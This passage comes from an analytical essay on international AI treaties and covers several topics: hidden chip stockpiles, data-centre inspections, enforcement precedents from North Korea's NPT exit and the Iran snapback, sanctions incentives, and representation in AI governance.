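The equipment isn't ready either. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects that getting it ready will take one or two years. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment is that core work on physical inspections, honest reporting and protection against hidden channels has not started or is behind schedule. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to the notes to Kokotajlo's interview, so money is probably not the main obstacle.

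### Chips that nobody declares

Norland could avoid the inspectors altogether by hiding some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces. Governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

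Outsiders can already find many of the large data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group locates them and estimates their computing power from news reports, satellite images and building permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to check compliance with future AI agreements. Such images would be less useful for detecting the project Kokotajlo's team imagined, which China builds under a hydroelectric power station using smuggled chips.

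The 98.5 per cent figure is near the cautious end of the team's range. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. Under those assumptions, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips.

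Smuggling gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Nearly 300,000 of these appeared in indictments and news investigations. Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach the total, one based on a guess that investigators had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips and the other on the number of dealers in China. The true total could plausibly be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

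Three per cent is twice the share that Plan A expects to lose track of. But these chips got past export controls, not treaty inspectors who could visit Chinese data centres. Many may be in ordinary commercial buildings that China would declare under a treaty. According to Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026), the US government believed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had a data centre full of restricted Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia, but was unsure how they had got there. The Americans apparently knew where the chips were even though sales records had failed to track them.

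### Would a hidden project take ten years?

The AI Futures Project calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found this baffling, because in the scenario the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence when the deal begins, and the hidden project could read all their published research afterwards.

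The team answers that the hidden project would have too few chips. In a reply under Mowshowitz's post, it estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. By the fivefold rule, a year's research would then take the project about 11 years. The team's more detailed model gives much the same result.

The estimates for open and hidden breaches therefore depend on the same uncertain number:

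| Each tenfold rise in compute speeds research up by | A year's explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute | With a thirtieth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 23 days | 3 years |
| 3 times | 6 weeks | 4½ days | 5 years |
| 5 times | 2 weeks | 14 hours | 11 years |

If chips matter less than the team thinks, the other parties would have longer to respond to a breach in a large data centre, but a hidden project would finish sooner. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies, without a deal, to get there in a few months.

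A new method that needed very few chips would undermine every estimate in the table. The reader who quoted the team's estimate points out that 1.5 million H100s have at least as much raw computing power as 1.5 million human brains, if a brain performs a million billion operations a second. The project would have plenty of hardware if it learned to use it as efficiently as a brain does. The team replies that researchers have long considered brain-like designs without success, and that such sudden leaps are rare.

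The team also says that its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that its model is still very uncertain. The team's best guess is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. It thinks the deal itself has about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or seriously weakening by then.

A ban is more exposed to hidden projects than Plan A is, because Plan A lets governments allow the open projects to move ahead if they suspect that a secret one is catching up. With the open projects stopped under a ban, a secret one has as long as it needs. MIRI's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would hardly slow it down, since 1.5 million H100s could reach that in about twelve minutes. Governments enforcing the ban would have to find the chips and also keep researchers from discovering methods that need fewer of them.

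The other proposals have different weak points:

| Proposal | The breach it is most exposed to | What has to happen in time |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's ban | Secret work on hidden chips | Inspectors or spies find the site |
| Compute-cap treaty | Open withdrawal with every chip intact | The others agree on a response within six months, plus however long Norland's training takes |
| Intelsat-style project | An open takeover of the data centres | The other founders use any kill switches before engineers disable them |
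| MacAskill's convention | Secret training during the one-month pause | Inspectors confirm within days that everyone has stopped |
| Plan A | Forbidden work in a monitored data centre | A rival stops the chips within days, or even hours |
| MAIM | Progress that outsiders can't see or interpret | Spies recognise the danger before the project is finished |

Slower AI progress would help with every row except perhaps the first, where it might also give a secret project more time to catch up with a frozen frontier. Better monitoring of declared data centres would help Plan A most, but it would help MAIM very little unless rivals agreed to let inspectors in.

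### What tests could settle

The most useful thing to measure is how much extra compute speeds up research. A company could give identical teams of AI researchers different numbers of chips, set them the same problems and compare their progress. This could show whether the fivefold rule is roughly right today, though not what happens with 10,000 times more chips.

Governments also need to know how soon AI will do most AI research. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's middle estimate for full automation was the end of 2028. He relied partly on the evaluation group METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AI can finish alone had been growing exponentially for years, although the newest models had become too good for METR's test to measure well. In November the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved the forecast earlier. The update says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers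 will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down a great deal. It bases this mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research.

The deal in Plan A comes in 2029, which could be too late on the team's new forecast. The scenario's reassuring estimates about hidden projects depend on the deal starting about a year before AI can take over coding. The team says hidden projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until an intelligence explosion was well under way.

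The 2026 work on network taps for monitoring consists of designs and feasibility studies, which can't show how well the taps would work against a determined government. Another proposed safeguard is to wipe the machines' memory regularly so that nobody can build up a forbidden model bit by bit. In an initial test, Amodo Design took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of machines, and more than 100 terabytes apparently remained unwiped. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might reduce the time to under an hour.

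A better test would use a whole working data centre. One team would try to hide a training run while a team of inspectors tried to find it, and both could use the best AI available. The organisers would record how many days detection took and how often the inspectors raised a false alarm. The United States and China could each run such a test at home, without a treaty, and compare the results in their AI dialogue.

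## Whether the remaining parties would act

Even if inspectors caught Norland within days, the other eleven parties would still have to act. Governments have often known about a violation for years without stopping it. North Korea openly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a nuclear arsenal. Iran broke the limits of a deal whose negotiators had taken care to make punishment automatic.

### How North Korea left the NPT

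North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but inspections began only in 1992. According to the IAEA, the inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared didn't match its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had more plutonium. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty.

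The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal. During North Korea's notice period, the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. North Korea then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). In October 1994 the United States promised to arrange new power reactors for North Korea if it froze and eventually dismantled its own nuclear plants. North Korea's first attempt to leave therefore ended in a bargain that it probably couldn't have got without giving notice.

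The bargain lasted eight years. In October 2002 the US government announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium building the reactors stopped delivering fuel oil. In December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003) quotes North Korea as saying "we have no intention to produce nuclear weapons".

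Lawyers still disagree about whether this exit was valid. The treaty's extraordinary-events clause let North Korea judge its own reasons for leaving, but it had given only a day's notice. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, Kirgis (2003) points out that this didn't necessarily void the exit, because the clause reads as a promise to give notice, not a condition of leaving. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports a general view that the exit took effect on 10 April 2003, after three months had passed, although the treaty's parties have never said so. Finke, however, writes that the United Nations does not recognise the exit as legitimate.

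The other states could have acted without settling whether North Korea's withdrawal was lawful. Kirgis explains that the Security Council may impose sanctions if it finds a threat to peace, even if a lawful withdrawal caused it. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, and it imposed none until North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. Five days later it unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea return to the NPT, banned trade with it in heavy weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, and froze the assets of people and organisations involved in its weapons programmes.

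That was 45 months after the exit. In the running example, Norland needs four months.

The Council kept adding sanctions on North Korea until December 2017, and China and Russia vetoed the next round in May 2022 (The Korea Times, 2024). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had 60 warheads in January 2026, twice as many as in 2023 (Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). South Korea's defence minister put the number at 80 to 120 in August (CNA, *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads*, 2026). The sanctions may well have slowed the programme, but they began after the first test and didn't reverse it.

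### A penalty designed to survive a veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for an end to UN sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. If Iran cheated, a vote to bring back the sanctions would probably have run into a Russian or Chinese veto, so the negotiators turned the vote around. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes the procedure, known as snapback:

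1. A participant that believes Iran is seriously violating the deal complains to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve the matter.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock.
3. The Council votes on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief.
4. Unless that resolution passes within the 30 days, the old sanctions return automatically.

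A veto at the third step brings the sanctions back, so a single permanent member could restore them even if Russia and China both objected.

The United States was the first party to leave the Iran nuclear deal, in May 2018, and it restored its own sanctions on Iran. The deal's snapback mechanism could only reimpose sanctions on Iran, so it could not be used to penalize the United States. Iran could respond only by doing less of what it had promised, much as Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows after a breach. It did so gradually, and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. It also complained that the European governments never delivered the trade they had promised.

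In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued in a letter, published by the UN Security Council (2020), that the Council's resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal had not changed this. Most of the other Council members disagreed and ignored the attempt. An AI treaty should specify whether a state that has left can still trigger its penalties.

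Britain, France and Germany began a complaint in January 2020 but put it on hold. They did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 40 times the enriched uranium the deal allowed, and the three countries' right to use snapback was due to expire in seven weeks. On 19 September the resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

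The three governments waited more than five and a half years after their first complaint before starting the automatic part of the procedure, which then worked as intended and took 30 days. They had reasons to wait, since they hoped to revive the deal and Iran was threatening to leave the NPT. Norland could give the remaining parties similar reasons to wait.

Russia and China then refused to accept the result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's representative told the Council, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations of the revived sanctions, but the Council had to appoint the panel's members by consensus and never did. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports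 that the two countries vetoed the panel's mandate on 17 September 2026. Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), and the United States has been seeking a new body to monitor them.

In the same month the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Council for keeping inspectors out. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions resolutions. This time the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the report.

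The effect of snapback alone is hard to judge because American and Israeli strikes on Iran came both before and after it. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) describes a standoff in November 2026, with the war unsettled and the US navy blockading Iranian ports. Most of the pressure on Iran now comes from the United States, which is willing to pay for it and doesn't need other countries to vote for it.

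### When the violator has a veto

The Security Council could agree on North Korea for a decade. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) notes that Russia had supported some of the toughest sanctions in history against the country. The Council's agreement ended when Russia, one of the enforcers, began to need weapons from North Korea after invading Ukraine.

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, while China abstained. In their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, 2024), the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea accused Russia of trying to silence an investigation into its own violations. Seven months later eleven governments set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but it has no UN authority and Russia has no duty to cooperate with it.

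Russia's treatment of Ukraine is a more serious case. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In both years it vetoed a Security Council resolution against its actions. The memorandum required the parties to consult if a dispute arose but set no penalty for violations.

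The United States and its allies imposed sanctions on Russia, and after the 2022 invasion they froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves and sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons. They would not fight Russia directly, mainly because it has nuclear weapons, and more than three years after the invasion Russia was still fighting. This was much more enforcement than sceptics of treaties might expect, but a response like it would be far too slow to stop a state about to gain decisive capability. Ukraine also couldn't get back the nuclear weapons it had given up, and any country asked to hand over chips or models in exchange for a promise could reasonably worry about the same thing.

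A veto on enforcement protects the strongest states almost by design. The UN Charter requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions about settling it peacefully, so the member may still vote on sanctions against itself. The United States and China could therefore each block UN sanctions over an AI treaty.

### Why each state would rather another acted

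Suppose three states, Arden, Belmar and Corvia, can punish Norland with sanctions. Each would gain 60 if Norland stopped. Each state that takes part loses 20 in trade and raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points.

If Arden joins in, it gains a quarter of 60, or 15, and pays 20, so it is better off staying out whatever the other two do. Belmar and Corvia make the same calculation, so nobody acts. Yet if all three acted, each would expect to gain 45 for a cost of 20. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Each state's sanctions help all three, but that state alone pays for them.

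Larger stakes could lead states to act alone. If each state would gain 100 from stopping Norland, its own sanctions would be worth 25 to it, and it would impose them even if the others didn't. A state that expected Norland to gain decisive capability should value stopping it at least that highly. But if Arden thinks there is only an even chance that the danger is real, its expected gain falls to 50 and the value of its own sanctions falls to 12.5. Governments that doubt an intelligence explosion will happen are therefore likely to leave enforcement to those that expect one.

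The other eight parties to the treaty could also share the cost. If they refunded 6 of the 20 to each state that imposed sanctions, its cost would fall to 14, which is less than it would gain by joining the sanctions. They would have to agree on the refund when they signed the treaty, because afterwards each would also be tempted to let the others pay for it.

Norland can also make offers of its own. How much it has to spend depends on how many states a successful punishment needs. Suppose now that enough sanctions would give a 75 per cent chance of stopping Norland, that fewer would achieve nothing, and that stopping it is again worth 60 to each state. A state whose participation is essential expects to gain 45 for its 20, so Norland would have to offer it about 25 to stay out:

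| States needed for success | States Norland must buy off | Roughly what it might cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three | One | 25 |
| Any two | Two | 50 |
| Any one | Three | 75 |

If the prize is worth 100 to Norland, a 75 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 75. Norland would give up 25 to avoid this, but it would gain nothing by giving up 75. Ordinary trade sanctions tend to belong in the top row, because one large country that keeps trading can undo much of their effect. Russia's change of sides over North Korea roughly fits the top row.

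Norland has a commitment problem too. A state that stays out in return for a promise of future wealth has to trust Norland to pay when nobody can force it to. Arden would be wise to ask for payment up front. It might still accept a bad bargain if it thought Norland would win anyway and remember who had helped.

### Penalties that need no new decision

Finke cautiously assumes that parties to an AI treaty could not shut down each other's computing. In that case, the great powers would face only minor material penalties for violations, and their main reason to comply would be their reputation. Negotiators can improve on this by making punishment the default, so that the violator has to win votes to escape it.

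A treaty could apply snapback to AI chips, so that exports to an accused party would stop 30 days after a complaint unless the parties voted to continue them. Suppose the treaty has twelve members, including Norland, and continuing the exports takes seven votes. If accused, Norland would need six allies to keep receiving chips, whereas it would need only one ally to block punishment that required the consensus of the other eleven.

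The Iranian case suggests several changes to the original design. Every party should be a possible target, including the most powerful. The right to complain shouldn't expire while the limits still apply. The monitors need a permanent mandate, and no single state should be able to block their appointment. Since governments may put off complaining for years, the countdown could start automatically after an easily observed event, such as a party refusing an inspection.

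The procedure is still slow. If the parties took 20 days to notice a breach and then used all 65 days of the Iranian procedure, the penalty would begin with 35 of Norland's 120 days left. The procedure would be useless against a two-week intelligence explosion. An automatic penalty also makes false accusations more dangerous. If one government could complain and then veto the resolution to continue supplies, the United States could cut off China's chips whenever it liked. A majority vote avoids this, though a majority can also be unfair.

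Norland could also deposit valuable assets with other countries. In the compliance model, after its breakthrough Norland would gain 40 by breaking the treaty and expect to lose only 8 through punishment. If it had earlier deposited assets worth 35 abroad, and was sure to forfeit them if it broke the treaty, its expected loss would be 43 and it would comply. The other parties wouldn't have to organise anything, since they would only have to keep the assets they already held.

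Russia's frozen reserves show some of the practical problems. Until December 2025, the European Union had to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so a single government friendly to Russia could have released the money. The EU then made the freeze indefinite. But when other members wanted to use the assets to finance Ukraine, Belgium objected that it might have to repay Russia alone, because most of the assets were held there. A treaty should specify in advance when a deposit is forfeit and require all the parties to share the holder's legal costs. Chips would make a better deposit than cash, since a dominant Norland might soon have more money than it could use.

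Kill switches and coded messages would set Norland back far more than an export ban, unless it found a way round them. An export ban doesn't depend on equipment inside Norland, but it stops only chips that haven't arrived yet.

### What chip suppliers can threaten

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have unusually strong leverage for now. At several steps in chip production, one country or even one company makes something that nobody else can. If Arden, Belmar and Corvia each controlled one such step, any one of them could cut off Norland's supply by itself. The bottom row of the table shows this case, in which buying them off costs the most.

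Competition would gradually weaken this position. If companies in two countries learned to make the same machine, both countries would have to refuse to sell it. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement is delayed, the more likely supply bottlenecks are to loosen. More suppliers would make chips cheaper and shortages rarer, but each new supplier would give Norland another government to try to win over.

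Norland could also learn to make the chips itself. Suppose it has 100 units of computing power and adds 10 a month. Without a cut-off, it would have 140 units after four months and 460 after three years. If its suppliers cut it off, and its existing chips don't wear out, it would have:

| Share of new chips Norland makes itself | After 4 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
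| Half | 120 | 280 |
| All | 140 | 460 |

If chip suppliers cut off a fully dependent Norland, it would have 78 per cent less computing power after three years than it would have had otherwise, but only 29 per cent less after four months. Suppliers can therefore do a lot to stop a state from building up for a race, but much less to stop one that already has enough chips to win. They would need to act when Norland refused its first inspection, or limit its stock of chips from the start. If they waited for proof of an intelligence explosion, they would lose most of their leverage.

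If Norland made half its own chips, the threat would be half as strong. It might still depend on foreign companies for spare parts and repairs, so its suppliers would keep some influence for a while. Once it made everything itself, they could apply only the ordinary pressure that any trading partner can. The parties would also lose the sales records that help inspectors count chips, because only Norland's own factories would keep records.

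Using this leverage can shorten how long it lasts, because a country that has lost its chip supply, or expects to, has a strong reason to build its own factories. China has spent heavily on its chip industry for years, and American export controls have given it another reason to. A treaty could offer complying parties a dependable supply of chips in return for limits on new chip factories, which would keep all of them dependent for longer. China would be unlikely to accept this unless the United States also came to depend on something it couldn't make at home.

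The United States depends on others for chips, especially Taiwan's factories and Dutch machines. In principle these suppliers could punish an American breach by withholding supplies. But Taiwan relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack, and the Netherlands relies on it as a NATO ally, so this would be extremely risky for either. They might manage it together with Japan and South Korea if all four had promised to do so in the treaty, though the United States would probably start by offering one of them an exemption.

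## Who is represented when only states sign

Even if enforcement worked and every government kept the AI treaty, most of the people living under it would have had no part in making it. Governments negotiate treaties, and in each of the main proposals on superintelligence, only a few governments would have much control over what happened next.

### Who would decide

| Proposal | Who decides | What other governments can do | What anyone else can do |
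|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat-style project | Nine founders, mainly the United States | Buy shares that carry votes | Buy shares without votes |
| MacAskill's convention | Mainly the United States | Pause their own AI development, then send delegates | No formal role |
| MIRI's ban | The United States and China, by consensus | Recommend changes, and join debates if invited | No formal role |
| Plan A | Governments, roughly according to their bargaining power | Bargain, or follow the rules in return for benefits | Read the research that companies publish |

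The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues lets the Executive Council share sensitive information with other parties and debate with them, but the Council chooses which parties to invite, and those invited get no vote. Under Plan A, other countries become what Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander doesn't think the plan strictly needs them, because no other country can do much with AI, and he describes including them as a nice gesture. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence, since China would object to being outvoted.

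Forethought admits that its list of nine founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends the list as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision.

The founders have about 9 per cent of the world's people, while the United States and China have about 21 per cent. But Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. If we count only countries with competitive national elections, the founders represent about 770 million people and MIRI's Council about 350 million. Including every state wouldn't solve this problem. Forethought considers a project led by the United Nations more legitimate than its own plan, but expects it to concede more to authoritarian governments and to risk deadlock in the Security Council.

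Some of the governments left out could make negotiators take them seriously by developing frontier AI together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies, in Europe and elsewhere, could pool their computing power and build competitive frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up. This wouldn't help a country with no chips to pool, and it would add another frontier project for the treaty to restrain.

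### What Tuvalu and India would get

Forethought's plan would split the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing, half equally between countries and half by population. If all 195 countries qualify and the world has 8.2 billion people, each country gets

5% ÷ 195 + 5% × (its population ÷ 8.2 billion)

| | Population | Equal part | Population part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
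| Tuvalu | 10,000 | 0.026% | 0.000006% | 0.026% |
| Mongolia | 3.5 million | 0.026% | 0.002% | 0.028% |
| India | 1.46 billion | 0.026% | 0.89% | 0.92% |
| All 54 African states | 1.55 billion | 1.38% | 0.95% | 2.33% |

India has about 146,000 times as many people as Tuvalu but would get 36 times as much equity. If the project paid out $1 trillion in profits, Tuvalu's share would be about $26,000 per person and India's about $6. Any country with fewer than 42 million people would get more from the equity divided equally among countries than from the equity divided by population.

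This is a compromise between treating states equally and treating people equally. Tuvalu would get about a hundred-thousandth of 1 per cent if only population counted, and as much as India if every state counted the same. But the choice of formula matters much less than the size of the reserve. All of Africa would hold 2.3 per cent, while the eight smaller founders would average 1.9 per cent each. The United States would hold 52 per cent, which is about 240 times as much per person as India.

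The reserve wouldn't get anyone onto the project's board either. A seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, and India would fall just short even if reserved equity counted as investment. India could buy enough equity to make up the difference. If the project raised $1 trillion, though, a 1 per cent stake would cost $10 billion, more than a hundred times Tuvalu's annual economic output.

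### Who is left out

Some people would be penalised because their government didn't sign. Under MIRI's draft, they couldn't own AI chips, and other countries could bomb a data centre in their city. If a country broke the Intelsat-style plan's training limit, a trade ban would affect its whole population. North Koreans would probably be among the first affected, although they have no say in what their government builds.

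A government that signs may not answer to its people. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived under autocracies in 2024. This figure includes India, whose government rejects the label. Forethought's draft treaty commits governments not to use AI to persecute people within their borders, but it gives those people no way to complain if a government breaks that commitment.

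Taiwan's 23 million people have an elected government that many states don't recognise. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the ban without becoming a party, much as it accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, it would give up more than almost any party, but it would have no formal vote on the rules.

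Stateless people don't have even an unresponsive government to negotiate for them. The UN's refugee agency counted about 4.4 million at the end of 2024, and the true number is probably much higher. If an AI project paid its benefits through governments, stateless people could easily get nothing.

People not yet born have the most at stake in total. They can benefit from a treaty without being represented, and if MIRI is right about the danger, its ban may be the reason they get to exist. But today's governments might also make decisions that later generations can't reverse. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* objects on these grounds to Plan A's epilogue, in which the distribution of wealth before AGI becomes permanent property rights over resources in space, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The sellers' descendants would be rich by present standards but permanently worse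 off than the buyers' descendants.

Nobody knows whether AI systems also have interests. Plan A would keep billions of AIs at work in guarded data centres. If they could suffer, a treaty that settled how many to run and how to treat them would affect them more than anyone else. Giving them votes would be a poor solution, because a company could make a million copies of one AI and train them all to agree with the company. Negotiators could instead appoint people to argue for the AIs' interests, as courts do for young children.

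### Should everyone affected have a say?

Many philosophers accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some say in it. A vote can't settle who belongs in the electorate, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Robert Goodin (2007) argues that the all-affected principle is the best way to settle the question, but shows that the obvious version of it is circular.

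According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan puts new data centres in the host countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". Suppose voters must decide whether the United States builds its new data centres at home or in Mongolia. If only people whom the decision actually affects may vote, Mongolians should vote if Mongolia is chosen and perhaps not otherwise. But nobody knows which country will be chosen until after the vote, and the result may depend on whether Mongolians take part.

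Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. This would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. That seems absurd for a parking law in Oslo, but much less so for a decision to build superintelligence, which could affect everyone.

The principle has other problems. Robert Nozick gave the example of a woman with four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but this doesn't entitle them to vote on whom she marries. People can also have very different stakes in a decision. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes giving people power in proportion to their stake. This might mean equal votes on whether to build superintelligence, since everyone could die. Mongolians should count for far more than Brazilians on where to put the data centres. Somebody would still have to measure the stakes, and governments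 would argue about the results.

Representing future people is also difficult because a fifty-year ban would change who met whom and therefore which children were born. This leaves no fixed group whose wishes a delegate could try to represent. A delegate could at most defend interests that any future person would have, such as living on a habitable planet.

Some philosophers prefer a narrower principle, under which only people whom a decision binds or coerces have a right to take part. This gives outsiders no say in most treaties, but it would give them one here because MIRI's draft denies them chips and threatens them with force. The draft's two-member Council therefore looks hard to justify on either principle.

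Eva Erman and Markus Furendal make a related criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024). They argue that people who write about governing AI often judge it by its results and neglect how decisions are made. They think political legitimacy also requires at least a minimum of democracy, which much existing global AI governance lacks. On this view, a ban imposed by two governments could save everyone's life and still be illegitimate. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may accept that loss of legitimacy.

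### Why leave it to states?

Only governments can pass laws that bind a chip factory and let inspectors into a data centre. Their treaty duties continue after an election, and if one breaks the treaty, the others know whom to punish. A charity that claims to represent future generations can't offer any of this, and nobody elected it. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that international institutions should rest mainly on fair agreements between democratic states, partly because states are still much better than any global body at making those in power answer to citizens.

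In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments don't represent their people, and a weak state may sign because it has no real alternative. A country that joined MIRI's proposed ban to avoid losing its supply of chips would be in that position. Buchanan and Keohane propose judging an institution by whether it respects basic rights, does better than the feasible alternatives and gives outsiders enough information to challenge it. A ban run by two governments might meet these standards if the alternative was an unregulated race, but only if those governments were much more open about military technology than they usually are.

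AI could also weaken the case for relying on states. Even autocrats need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. If machines did all this, governments would have less reason to care about citizens who were "just mouths to feed", in the words of the notes to Kokotajlo's interview on 80,000 Hours. Citizens could lose influence over their governments at the same time as those governments gained control of superintelligence.

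Plan A is meant to prevent this by paying citizens a dividend and making companies publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the ingredient list on food. Outside experts could then check whether a president had secretly ordered the AIs to be loyal to him. This would help people in every country, including those without a vote in the treaty. But Kokotajlo doesn't think it would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator.

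### Workers and employers at the ILO

Treaty bodies can include delegates who don't represent governments. Since 1919, each member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has sent two government delegates, one worker delegate and one employer delegate to its annual conference. Each delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate can vote against the same country's government delegates.

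The conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a labour convention. Governments have half the votes, so even if they all voted in favour, they would need the support of a third of the other delegates. If all the workers' delegates were opposed, they could block a convention with the support of slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. The non-government delegates therefore have real power over what goes into a treaty. However, governments don't have to ratify the finished convention and are only required to put it before their national authorities, usually parliament.

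Delegates can also file a complaint against a state that breaks a convention it has ratified. In June 1996, 25 workers' delegates did so over forced labour in Myanmar. A commission of inquiry confirmed the abuses in 1998, and in 2000 the ILO asked its members to review their relations with the country, a step it had never taken before. An AI treaty could give AI researchers a similar right, since they might notice a breach well before a foreign government did. The procedure would have to be much faster than the ILO's, which took more than four years, because Norland needs four months.

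The ILO's model works less well where unions aren't free. Governments nominate the worker and employer delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations, and in a one-party state the party may control those organisations. Unions also have few members among the roughly 60 per cent of the world's workers who are in informal jobs. On an AI treaty body, seats for industry would probably go to the companies that want to build superintelligence.

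### A hundred people chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly can reach people who belong to no organisation. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis used a lottery to choose 100 people from around the world, with more places for more populous regions. The members heard from experts, deliberated online with interpreters and presented a declaration during the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The UN Secretary-General had praised the project, but no government had to adopt the declaration or respond to it.

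An assembly of 100 people drawn by lottery from the world's population would also be only a rough guide to world opinion. If exactly half of humanity supported a ban, the share of members supporting it would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent. With 1,000 members, the range would shrink to about 47 to 53 per cent. India would get about 18 of the 100 seats, and Tuvalu would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting one.

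Assemblies have had more influence when a government promised to act on their advice. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament took up the question, the government called a referendum, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in May 2018. The assembly could only make recommendations, but politicians had set up a way for those to lead to a decision.

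The parties to an AI treaty could do the same for one or two major choices. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is, among other things, "strong public buy-in". Their conditions for lifting the ban they propose are mostly about safety research and controls on misuse, and include no test of public support. Their treaty could add one by requiring a large global assembly to approve any decision to resume development. The United States and China would be more likely to accept this than to give up their vetoes, since the assembly could only prolong a ban they had already chosen.

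A lottery can't include people who haven't been born. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, and public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to. A treaty body could have a similar official, who would at least force it to explain a permanent decision in public.

### One signature for a whole population

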